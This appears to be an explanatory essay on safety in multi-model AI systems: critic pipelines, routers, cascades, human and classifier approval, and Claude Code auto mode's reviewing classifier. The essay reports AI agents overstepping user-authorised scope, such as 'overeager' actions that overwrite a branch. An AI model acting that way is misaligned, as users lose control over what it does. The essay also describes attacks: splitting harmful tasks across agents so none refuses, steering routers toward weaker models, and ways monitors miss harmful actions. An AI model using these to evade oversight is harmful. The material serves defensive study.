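The repair and damage rates look low because they appear to be shares of all questions, including those with nothing to repair. With GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, the pipeline answered 90.9 per cent of AGIEval correctly, although the planner was wrong on about 40 per cent. The later stages must have repaired most of its errors. As executor and as critic, every model repaired more answers than it damaged. Claude had the narrowest margin as critic, damaging about five correct answers for every eight wrong ones it repaired. The rates are a poor guide to which model is the best critic, because Gemini always followed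 Claude or another Gemini and probably had fewer errors to find.

Barrak also credits structured handoffs, with defined roles and a record of each stage, with gains of up to 36 points over plain pipelines. The largest gain came from three copies of Claude, whose accuracy on PythonIO rose from 61.4 to 97.6 per cent. But Claude was already right about 96 per cent of the time as planner, before the executor or critic had contributed. In Barrak's single-model test, it was right only 53.5 per cent of the time. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the prompts posed the question.

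*The Critic Can Hurt* (2026), a study of automated machine learning, recommends testing any critic against the same system without one. The nearest comparison in Barrak's data is between a single Gemini model, which scored 92.4, 99.2 and 84.5 per cent on the three sets of questions, and a pipeline of three, which scored 93.5, 99.2 and 85.2. The pipeline gained about one percentage point at best, while the structured pipelines generally cost two to three times as much as a single model. Multiple-choice questions may understate a critic's value for long tasks, where there is more to check.

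### When a refusal does not stop the action

Models trained for safety often refuse harmful requests, but in a multi-model system other components may be free to ignore the refusal. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* that when the agents that can act come after those that judge safety, the judgement may become "advisory rather than binding".

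Suppose a dishonest employee asks the expense assistant to pay a supplier that doesn't exist, and the company has split the orchestrator into a planner and an executor. The planner writes that the supplier is not on file and the request looks like fraud. The executor, which has the payment tool, reads this note along with the account number and the amount. It can still pay unless the code halts the job when the planner raises a concern. If the planner sends only the account number and the amount, the executor has no reason to refuse. A user's limits can also be lost in this handoff without any attacker, as in MasDrift.

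An orchestrator's refusal is stronger if the other agents receive work only from it, because a refused request then goes no further. The weakness of this design is that when the orchestrator agrees, nothing else checks its decision against the full request.

### Thirteen architectures and a malicious user

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Hagag and colleagues measured how much the choice of architecture matters. They adapted three existing collections of harmful tasks: 100 in a web browser, 160 requests for malicious code, and 44 on a desktop computer. A malicious user gave each task directly to the system. The 13 architectures were a single agent, six designs in which an orchestrator directed one to four executors, a chain, a mesh of peers, and four variations in what the agents could see of their own or each other's work.

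For each run, Hagag and colleagues recorded whether the system refused while planning, refused after delegation, took harmful actions without finishing, or completed the harmful task. None of the agents' prompts mentioned safety, so every refusal came from the models' training. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task in six of the architectures.

| Architecture | Browser | Code | Desktop |
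|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator with one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

On browser tasks, the single agent refused 75 per cent of requests while planning. An orchestrator with one executor refused 94 per cent, but with two specialists it refused 40 per cent. The specialists themselves refused just 2 per cent of the tasks. In one example, the single agent refused to send an email impersonating a vendor, while the orchestrator with four specialists had one fill in the fields and another click "send". Each specialist saw only its own instruction.

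The specialists' ignorance explains why they didn't refuse, but not why refusals fell at planning, since the orchestrator saw the whole request in every design. Directing specialists somehow made GPT-4o less likely to refuse. Working one action at a time doesn't fully explain this, because an orchestrator that directed a single executor step by step still refused 82 per cent of the time. Giving every agent the full history of actions and reasoning didn't help. With four specialists, harmful completion went from 31 to 33 per cent. In their summary of *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag and colleagues say they have no coherent theory of these effects.

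The chain was worst for code. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program in a fixed order, and it refused only 8.1 per cent of requests while planning. Hagag and colleagues suggest that because this order resembles normal engineering, a harmful request reaches later agents as an ordinary specification. The reviewing agent was also instructed to check correctness, so it could approve working malware. A critic added to the chain for safety would need to check for harm and have the power to stop the job.

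No architecture was safest on every kind of task. Of the three ways to connect four specialists, the orchestrator was the riskiest on browser tasks and the safest on the other two kinds of task. A system's usefulness does not predict its safety either. The two-specialist design completed 95.2 per cent of harmless browser tasks, against 92.9 per cent for the single agent, so a company that tested only ordinary work would probably prefer it, even though it completed nearly four times as many harmful tasks. A mesh with shared memory did well on both counts, completing 97.6 per cent of harmless tasks and 8 per cent of harmful ones.

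Small differences in these results mean little. On the desktop, 4.5 per cent is only two tasks and 15.9 per cent seven. GPT-4o could do almost none of the harmless desktop tasks, so it may have avoided some of the harmful ones only because it could not do them. Language models also judged the outcomes, and a late spot check found discrepancies in 7 per cent of the logs examined. The browser and code effects are too large for these problems to explain.

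### Better architecture or better models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several generations of models have replaced it. Hagag and colleagues found much smaller effects with newer, better-trained models. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks under any architecture, and none of the code tasks under any division into roles. Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7 per cent of the browser tasks. Two open models completed far more harmful tasks when an orchestrator directed two specialists. Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9 to 40 per cent, and Llama 70B's from 27 to 42. Hagag and colleagues write that the model "matters as much or more than the architecture".

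The figures for browser tasks support that. With two specialists, the rate ranged from 1 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 42 per cent for Llama, a wider spread than GPT-4o's across all the architectures. A company that could afford to use only the best-trained model would remove most of the risk that Hagag and colleagues measured on those tasks.

A system can also do harm without completing a harmful task. An unfinished fraud, for example, can still cost money if the actions taken were payments. When GPT-5.4's orchestrator gave a single executor a detailed plan to carry out in one go, the system completed 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks and took harmful actions without finishing in another 25 per cent. GPT-5.4 alone took harmful actions without finishing in only 3 per cent. On the desktop, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4 per cent of harmful tasks alone and 15.9 per cent with one executor, though that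 difference is only two tasks.

Even recent models have trouble refusing harmful tasks they cannot recognise. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that six of seven agents, including ones using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96 per cent of harmful tasks presented whole, but only 5.5 to 16.6 per cent when each request showed a fragment of the task. This is compatible with GPT-5.4's good results, because Hagag and colleagues' orchestrators always received the whole request and could refuse it. Better training helps a component refuse harmful tasks when the architecture gives it the information it needs to recognise them.

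A strong orchestrator also can't fully compensate for weaker subagents. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested how often agents accepted forged facts from a data store. In Claude Code, Opus 5 accepted one of 180 when it read the store itself. When it relied on Haiku 4.5 subagents, the system accepted 20, close to the 22 that Haiku accepted alone. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none by itself and 44 when it worked through the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The orchestrators could reject nearly all the forgeries when they read the store directly, but their subagents sent them reports that had already accepted the forgeries as fact.

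The evidence therefore suggests that both the choice of model and the design around it matter. For the expense company, the most promising arrangement is probably a capable reviewer that sees the employee's original request, the receipt and the exact payment call, with a payment tool that rejects any call the reviewer vetoes. Hagag and colleagues tested no monitors or policy checks, so their results don't show how much harm such a reviewer would prevent.

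## Votes, routers and cascades

A company can also give the same claim to several models, or choose one of several models to handle it. A selector, such as a vote count, a judging model, a router or a numerical threshold, then determines which answer counts. Users rarely see the selector, but changing it often prevents more mistakes than improving the best answering model.

### Votes and judges

Suppose three models each vote on whether to pay a claim, and the software follows the majority. No single vote is binding, because the other two can override it. If the result is 2–1, each of the two winning votes is decisive, because changing either would reverse the outcome. No single vote is decisive in a 3–0 result, even if all three models made the same mistake.

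If each of the three models is right on 80 per cent of claims and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 89.6 per cent. The company could instead use a judge, a model that reads the three answers and picks one. Accuracy would then depend on the judge as well as the models. At least one answer is right on 99.2 per cent of claims, so a perfect judge would reach that figure, while one that picked at random would be right on only 80 per cent.

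The errors are unlikely to be independent if all three models read the receipt summary that leaves out the returned deposit. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that without new information, no network of models can beat a single ideal decision-maker who has the same evidence. Real models are not ideal, so a vote can still cancel out random errors, but it can't recover the deposit missing from the summary. Showing the photographed receipt to only one voter might not help either, because the other two could outvote it.

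### Choosing a model before it answers

A router has to predict which model will do well before any of them has answered. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared ways of choosing among five model configurations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Random choice got 92.0 per cent of the answers right, and a perfect selector would have got 97.8 per cent. A learned router, which predicted success from the models' internal activity before they answered, reached 94.1 per cent, about a third of the possible gain over random choice. It came much closer to the perfect selector on cost, at 43 cents for the whole test, compared with 42 cents for the perfect selector and a dollar for random choice.

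Commercial routers make a similar trade. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes a classifier that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost. Practitioners asked how accurate the stakes score would remain over a long agent session. Their concern is reasonable, since a short, simple message like "approve number 14" might release a very large payment.

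### A cascade with 1,000 claims

In a cascade, the software gives the cheaper model's answer a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold t:

accept the first answer if s(x) ≥ t; otherwise defer to the stronger model

*When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) traces model cascades to CascadeBERT, which used small language models, and credits FrugalGPT (2023) with extending them to large ones. According to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), FrugalGPT queries a list of models in order, scores each answer and returns the first answer that passes the threshold for its step. It learns the list and the thresholds together. Other cascades base the score on the probabilities a model gave to its own words, how consistently it answers when asked again, or the confidence it states.

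Suppose the expense company processes 1,000 claims with a cascade of two models. The small model settles 700 and gets 4 per cent wrong, which is 28 mistakes. The large model settles the other 300 and gets 1 per cent wrong, which is 3 mistakes. If the company tells its auditors that the system "uses" the large model, they will look for the cause of the mistakes there, even though the small model made most of them.

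Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, measure a stage's contribution to the system's errors by multiplying the share of all queries it accepts by its error rate on them:

0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.028 + 0.003 = 0.031

A stage with a high error rate may add little to the system's error rate if it accepts few queries. In one example, a stage accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong, so its error rate is 20 per cent, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the system's.

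### What moving the threshold does

Suppose the threshold in the example is 0.80, a call to the small model costs 1 cent, and a call to the large one costs 20 cents. A deferred claim then costs 21 cents, because the company pays for both calls. The table shows how the results might change at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Settled by small model | Wrong | Settled by large model | Wrong | Total wrong | Cost in dollars |
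|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 900 | 58 | 100 | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 700 | 28 | 300 | 3 | 31 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 4 | 600 | 5 | 9 | 130 |
| Large model only | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 7 | 7 | 200 |

With the threshold at 0.80, replacing the large model with a perfect one would prevent three errors. Halving the small model's error rate would prevent 14, and raising the threshold to 0.95 would prevent 22 without changing either model. The large model makes only four errors on the 700 claims that the small one settled, so it would have correctly answered at least 24 of the 28 that the small model got wrong. In those cases, the decision to accept the small model's answer determined the outcome. The large model's errors rise from two to seven as the threshold rises, so the system would appear to be getting worse if only those errors were counted.

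The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Ao and colleagues show that the best rule for calling in human review compares the expected loss from acting now with the expected loss from review. The same comparison works for deferring to a stronger model if the expected loss includes that model's errors. Suppose each wrong decision costs the company 100 dollars. Accepting one of the 700 answers then has an expected loss of 4 dollars, while deferring it costs 20 cents for the call and about 57 cents for the large model's expected errors. The company should defer, and on these figures it shouldn't use a cascade for payments at all.

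Developers can instead choose the threshold before deployment to reach a target deferral rate on test data, as in an example from *Forced Deferral* (2026). The 700–300 split then reflects a budget decision made before anyone has seen a claim, and it will shift if next month's claims are harder.

A developer can aim for accuracy instead. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes a way to use cases with known answers to choose a threshold that limits the error rate among accepted answers. Sun and colleagues limit how much each stage can contribute to total errors, test every stage on separate data, and switch the cascade on only if all stages pass. Their main comparison allowed wrong accepted answers on 45 per cent of queries, so it provides little evidence on whether the method would be practical at the error rates a payments department could tolerate.

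A threshold can work only as well as the score it is applied to. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine kinds of score. The best two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points, and usually nothing.

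Bouchard's explanation is that deferring helps only when the current model is wrong and a later one is right. Many scores partly measure how hard a question is for every model, so the cascade passes on questions that the later models also get wrong. In the expense assistant, for example, a blurred receipt would get a low score and go to the large model, which couldn't read it either. In simulations where scores accurately reflected only the current model's errors, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when equally accurate scores also reflected shared difficulty.

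### When to act on a debate

Models can also discuss a question before the system acts, and many such systems stop once the models agree. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tested this rule with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on multiple-choice questions from eight fields. The models disagreed at first in 1,963 of 4,158 test cases, and 469 of these ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. The total was 586 including the cases where they agreed on a wrong answer from the start.

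Wang and colleagues therefore add a step that determines whether to act or defer. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns uncertain predictions into a shortlist with a known chance of including the right answer. Suppose the company has 19 past claims with known correct decisions and accepts a 10 per cent chance (α = 0.1) that the shortlist will omit the correct decision.

1. The three models debate each past claim and state a probability for every possible decision. The software averages the three probabilities to get a pooled probability.
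2. For each past claim, the software calculates 1 minus the pooled probability of the correct decision. A high result means that the models gave the truth little weight.
3. The software sorts the 19 results and takes the one in position (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18 as the cut-off q. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new claim, the shortlist contains every decision with a pooled probability of at least 1 − q = 0.30.
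5. If one decision remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends the shortlist to a person, and if none does, it asks for a full review.

Suppose the models give "pay in full" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on a new claim, and "pay part" 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The pooled probabilities are 0.60 and 0.33, with 0.07 left for "reject". With a majority vote, the system would pay in full, by two to one. The conformal rule leaves two decisions, so the system wouldn't act.

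The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new claim is the same kind of case as the 19 old ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions among theirs. In 18 of those positions it is no higher than the cut-off, which means that the correct decision is on the shortlist. In general,

P(the correct answer is on the shortlist) ≥ 1 − α

The condition, called exchangeability, is that swapping the new case with an old one would not change the probabilities. It would fail if the company changed its travel policy, or if a dishonest employee designed claims to get through. The individual models do not need to state accurate probabilities, so in the ICML 2026 listing of this work, Wang and colleagues recommend calibrating the output of the whole pipeline instead of each agent's output.

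The guarantee holds only on average over cases and for a round of debate chosen in advance, so it does not cover a system that stops at the first round with a single answer left. It also does not ensure that a lone remaining answer is right 90 per cent of the time. If the shortlist omitted the correct answer in 10 of 100 claims and only 40 claims had a single answer left, all 10 misses could be among those 40, and a quarter of the automatic decisions would then be wrong.

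With α at 0.05, the shortlist after the last round held more than one answer in 81.9 per cent of the 586 cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer, so the system would have deferred those cases to a person. It would also have deferred 31.9 per cent of the 3,434 cases where the models agreed on the right answer. About seven in ten of the unanimous answers sent to a person would therefore have been correct. In mathematics the method flagged only 11.4 per cent of wrong agreements, while in law it left so many answers open that the system would have settled just 6.2 per cent of questions by itself.

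Simpler rules did about as well. A rule that acted only when the top pooled probability reached 0.95 flagged 79.4 per cent of the wrong agreements and 26.8 per cent of the right ones. The conformal method's advantages are its guarantee and its shortlist, which gives the reviewer fewer options to consider. A company that can't rely on exchangeability may do better with a plain threshold, which is easier to explain and misses few additional errors.

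### Routers in products

OpenAI released a router to a very large number of users with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on conversation type, complexity, need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on signals that included users' switches between models, their preferences among responses, and measured correctness.

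Goldman's *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) reports that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the router, or "autoswitcher", had failed for part of a day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users had taken the router's failure for a fault in the model. Altman also promised changes to the router's decision boundary, its equivalent of a threshold.

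In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from free and low-cost accounts to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Paying users now set the level of thinking themselves, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, another model may answer once they reach a usage limit.

Companies also reroute requests for safety, to either a more or a less capable model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model whatever model the user had selected. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes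 classifiers that sent Codex requests suspected of cyber misuse from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber capabilities, and acknowledges that they could also reroute legitimate requests.

Anthropic's Fable models have a similar arrangement. The company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request and send many of those about offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology and some kinds of AI development to an older Opus model. The Claude apps show a notice of the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered. API developers get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

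The position of this boundary matters to users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, preferring false alarms to the chance of helping someone make a weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing. That update could change which of two models answers a question about a blood test.

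Rerouting also makes it harder to tell what a benchmark score measures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers had blocked. When Vals AI counted the blocked questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56 per cent. The first figure measures the combined system, and neither shows what Fable could do alone. In Claude Code, testers had to search a separate event log to see which model had answered.

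Users can take a switch between models into account only if they know about it. Willison recounts that Anthropic at first reduced Fable's effectiveness on some requests about frontier AI development without telling the user, then apologised and replaced this with a visible fallback. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* tells developers about an automatic retry on Opus 4.8, which is marked in the response. A company that uses such a service for payments should save that mark with each decision, along with any score and threshold of its own, because otherwise an investigator may blame a model that never processed the claim.

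### Inputs that change the selection

A router or a scoring rule takes input that outsiders may have written, so they can influence which model does the work. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, call resistance to such influence "control plane integrity". They found that text added to a query could make open-source and commercial routers send almost any query to the stronger model, without making the answers worse. *Forced Deferral* describes the same weakness in cascades that handle images, where an attacker can lower the first model's confidence score, and the immediate harm in both cases is a larger bill.

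Steering a request to a weaker model is more serious when the system takes actions. *RerouteGuard* (2026) warns that manipulated queries can reach a model that gives poorer answers or has weaker safeguards than the one the router should have chosen. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the strongest model, because it never receives the request. In the expense assistant, if an employee could make a doubtful claim look routine, the small model would check it.

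Safety classifiers can also react to text that the user did not write. Anthropic's checks cover files, search results and other material the model reads. After a switch, the Claude apps stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. One attached document could therefore change which model handles everything after it, even if nobody intended that.

The expense company could limit the problem by choosing the model based on facts that the claimant doesn't control. For example, ordinary code could send every claim above 500 dollars, and every claim with a new bank account, to the large model regardless of its score. The amount would have to come from the payment call, since a claimant can influence the receipt summary. Claimants could then no longer get the weaker checker for the largest payments by rewording a claim. The payment tool would still need a gate, because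 the large model can be wrong too.

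## Approval by people and by reviewing models

A developer can require a person or a model to approve every payment before it goes out. The approval is then the output that commits the system to the payment, but it can still be a formality. If the expense company's finance manager clicks "approve" on 200 payments in one morning, the orchestrator has in effect chosen which payments go out.

### Formal and real authority

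Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists terms for this gap. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision that goes to whoever has the information. A boss who knows little about a proposal often does best to accept it if the subordinate's aims are close enough to hers, because an alternative picked blindly would probably be worse.

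In their model, a principal (here simply the boss) can overrule an agent who proposes projects. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth b to him. If his favourite goes ahead, she gets αB on average, so α measures how well his choices serve her. If hers goes ahead, he gets βb. With effort, she learns the value of every project with probability E, at a cost of g_P(E), and he does so with probability e, at a cost of g_A(e). Their expected payoffs are:

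u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

u_A = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

The first term in each line covers the cases where she is informed and picks her own favourite. The second covers the cases where only he is informed and she accepts his proposal. In those cases he has real authority, although she keeps the formal authority throughout. Each of them adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained:

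(1 − αe)·B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)·b = g_A′(e)

The first equation helps explain why people approve some prompts without checking them. Suppose a developer supervises a coding agent that always has a proposal (e = 1). The best command is worth 10 dollars to the developer, and checking with probability E costs 5E² dollars, so g_P′(E) = 10E. If the agent's proposals are worth half as much as the best command on average (α = 0.5), the developer checks half of them. If they are worth 97 per cent as much, then 0.03 × 10 = 10E, and the developer checks 3 in 100. On these assumptions, it is sensible for the developer to check less often as the agent improves.

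The share of proposals that get checked falls further as agents are added. When one principal supervises m agents, the marginal cost of checking depends on the total effort, mE. With ten such agents, the developer in the example would check 3 proposals in 1,000. Aghion and Tirole also show that urgent decisions get more cursory checks. They find that overload has one benefit, because subordinates put more work into proposals when they expect fewer refusals. That benefit probably does not apply to a coding agent, whose effort depends little on how often its user refuses.

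Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that a proposal that suits only the agent never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. This fits coding agents badly, because a proposal that deletes a database does leave the principal worse off. For such cases, they note that an uninformed principal can still use her formal authority by rejecting every proposal until the agent discloses verifiable information that rules out the harmful option.

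### What the prompt leaves out

Most approval prompts don't show what an action will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which an agent might propose when a user wants to remove old build files and compile again. What it deletes depends on the project's Makefile. In one project it removes only the build folder, and in another it removes the source code and its history. The prompt shows the same command in both cases, so even an approver who reads every word can't tell which will happen.

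*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on reviewing the details because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. Anthropic and Perplexity both named it a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

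One remedy is to send reviewers fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a budget and compares a guard that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. A malicious request near the end of the second guard's queue is more likely to be approved, even though that guard nominally provides more oversight.

Another remedy is to give the approver better evidence. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox before anyone approves it. A reviewing model gets a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state. On 102 tasks with harmful code hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool, Caper let harm through in 7.8 per cent, against 35.3 to 94.1 per cent for six existing systems. It wrongly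 blocked 1 per cent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six, Claude Code's auto mode, used the same reviewing model as Caper, so much of the difference between those two probably comes from the evidence the reviewer received.

This method works only for effects that software can undo. Caper turns off outside network access because resetting the sandbox cannot reverse a transfer that has reached the bank. For the expense company, the nearest equivalent would be a prompt containing the photographed receipt alongside the account and amount taken from the payment call itself.

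### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic has moved most approvals in Claude Code from the user to a model. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview, a middle option between constant approval prompts and a setting that skips them all. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design.

Claude Code allows many actions without review: reading and searching, any action that a narrow user rule permits, and most edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later through version control. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation: the subordinate acts without asking, and the boss steps in afterwards only if the loss is large enough to justify reversing the action. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and requests to start subagents go to the reviewing model, which Anthropic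 calls the classifier. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends broad user rules such as "allow anything that starts with python", because they would let almost any command skip review.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removed the results because hostile text usually arrives in them. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current version also reads the project's standing instructions, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code tells the classifier whether there is any. Without the tools' results, however, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the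 job's number in a search or made it up.

The classifier reviews an action in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If this first stage flags the action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

A separate scan checks files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent. The scan only warns, so the classifier still has to stop any harmful call that follows.

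When the main agent starts a subagent, the classifier checks the handoff and can block it. Anthropic put a check there because, inside the subagent, the handoff takes the place of the user's message and makes the task look fully authorised. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same review as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions but can only attach a warning to the report, since by then the subagent has already acted.

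These checks are relevant to the finance manager's instruction to prepare payments but not to pay. According to Anthropic, the classifier treats a limit stated in conversation as a reason to block, and the agent's own view that a condition has been met does not lift the limit. But the limit exists only in the transcript and can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. In a chain of subagents, a handoff that omits the limit but does not look dangerous might also pass the first check, and the later checks would then treat it as the user's wishes.

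After a block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the action doesn't run. Users can approve a blocked action in conversation, but only by naming what makes it dangerous. For instance, "You can force-push" does not permit overwriting a particular branch.

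### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic tested the original classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions.

| Stage | Harmless real actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic had only 52 real examples, so the 17 per cent miss rate represents about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The second stage leads to more misses but far fewer interruptions.

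Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent matters, because dangerous actions are rare. If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, then out of a million actions the classifier would block 830 dangerous ones and 3,996 harmless ones, or nearly five harmless actions for every dangerous one. If each block went straight to the user, most of those prompts would again be for harmless commands. Having the agent look for another route first avoids that.

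In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, one user asked to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness with 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that exceeded that scope. Some never reached the classifier because it did not review edits to project files, which made up 36.8 per cent of state-changing actions. Agents often made such edits to get the same effect when the usual command was unavailable. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable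 ones. These rates do not describe ordinary use today, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous and the test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context. They do suggest that automatic approval is especially unreliable when the user's request is vague.

### The move to default

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, and later versions extended this to interactive sessions on every plan. In an October update, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic justifies the change by comparing the classifier with people.

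Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in Anthropic's earlier account. That figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading the prompts, because most concern routine commands. Codex's reviewing agent also approves nearly every real request, yet Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions. Judging whether an approver exercises real authority requires knowing how often it rejects bad proposals.

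Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

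It follows that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110. The table converts these results into rates per 1,000 dangerous commands.

| Approver | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 136 | 864 |
| Person, early in a session | about 170 | about 830 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | about 50 | about 950 |
| Classifier | 890 | 110 |
| Classifier and person, either can refuse | 896 | 104 |

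Adding human review to the classifier stops only six more commands per 1,000. If people and the classifier made independent mistakes, people would have caught about 15 of the 110 commands that the classifier missed. Those commands were evidently harder for people to judge too, or looked less dangerous. People might do better than these testers if they saw only a handful of prompts a day, but worse if they knew that a classifier had already checked the command.

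The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to be chance, but the set-up probably exaggerates people's carelessness. The testers had no code of their own to lose and no warning that an ordinary task might include a dangerous command. People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The software asked participants about actions as they came up, and they approved 96 of the 238 that exceeded the task and refused the rest, about 60 per cent. That analysis was exploratory and used only seven different actions. Human catch rates depend on the setting, but even the better figure is well below the classifier's.

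Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. When the company Trajectory Labs tested agents with planted instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the result mostly reflects the agents' own resistance. The reviewer made a larger difference in Codex, where it cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

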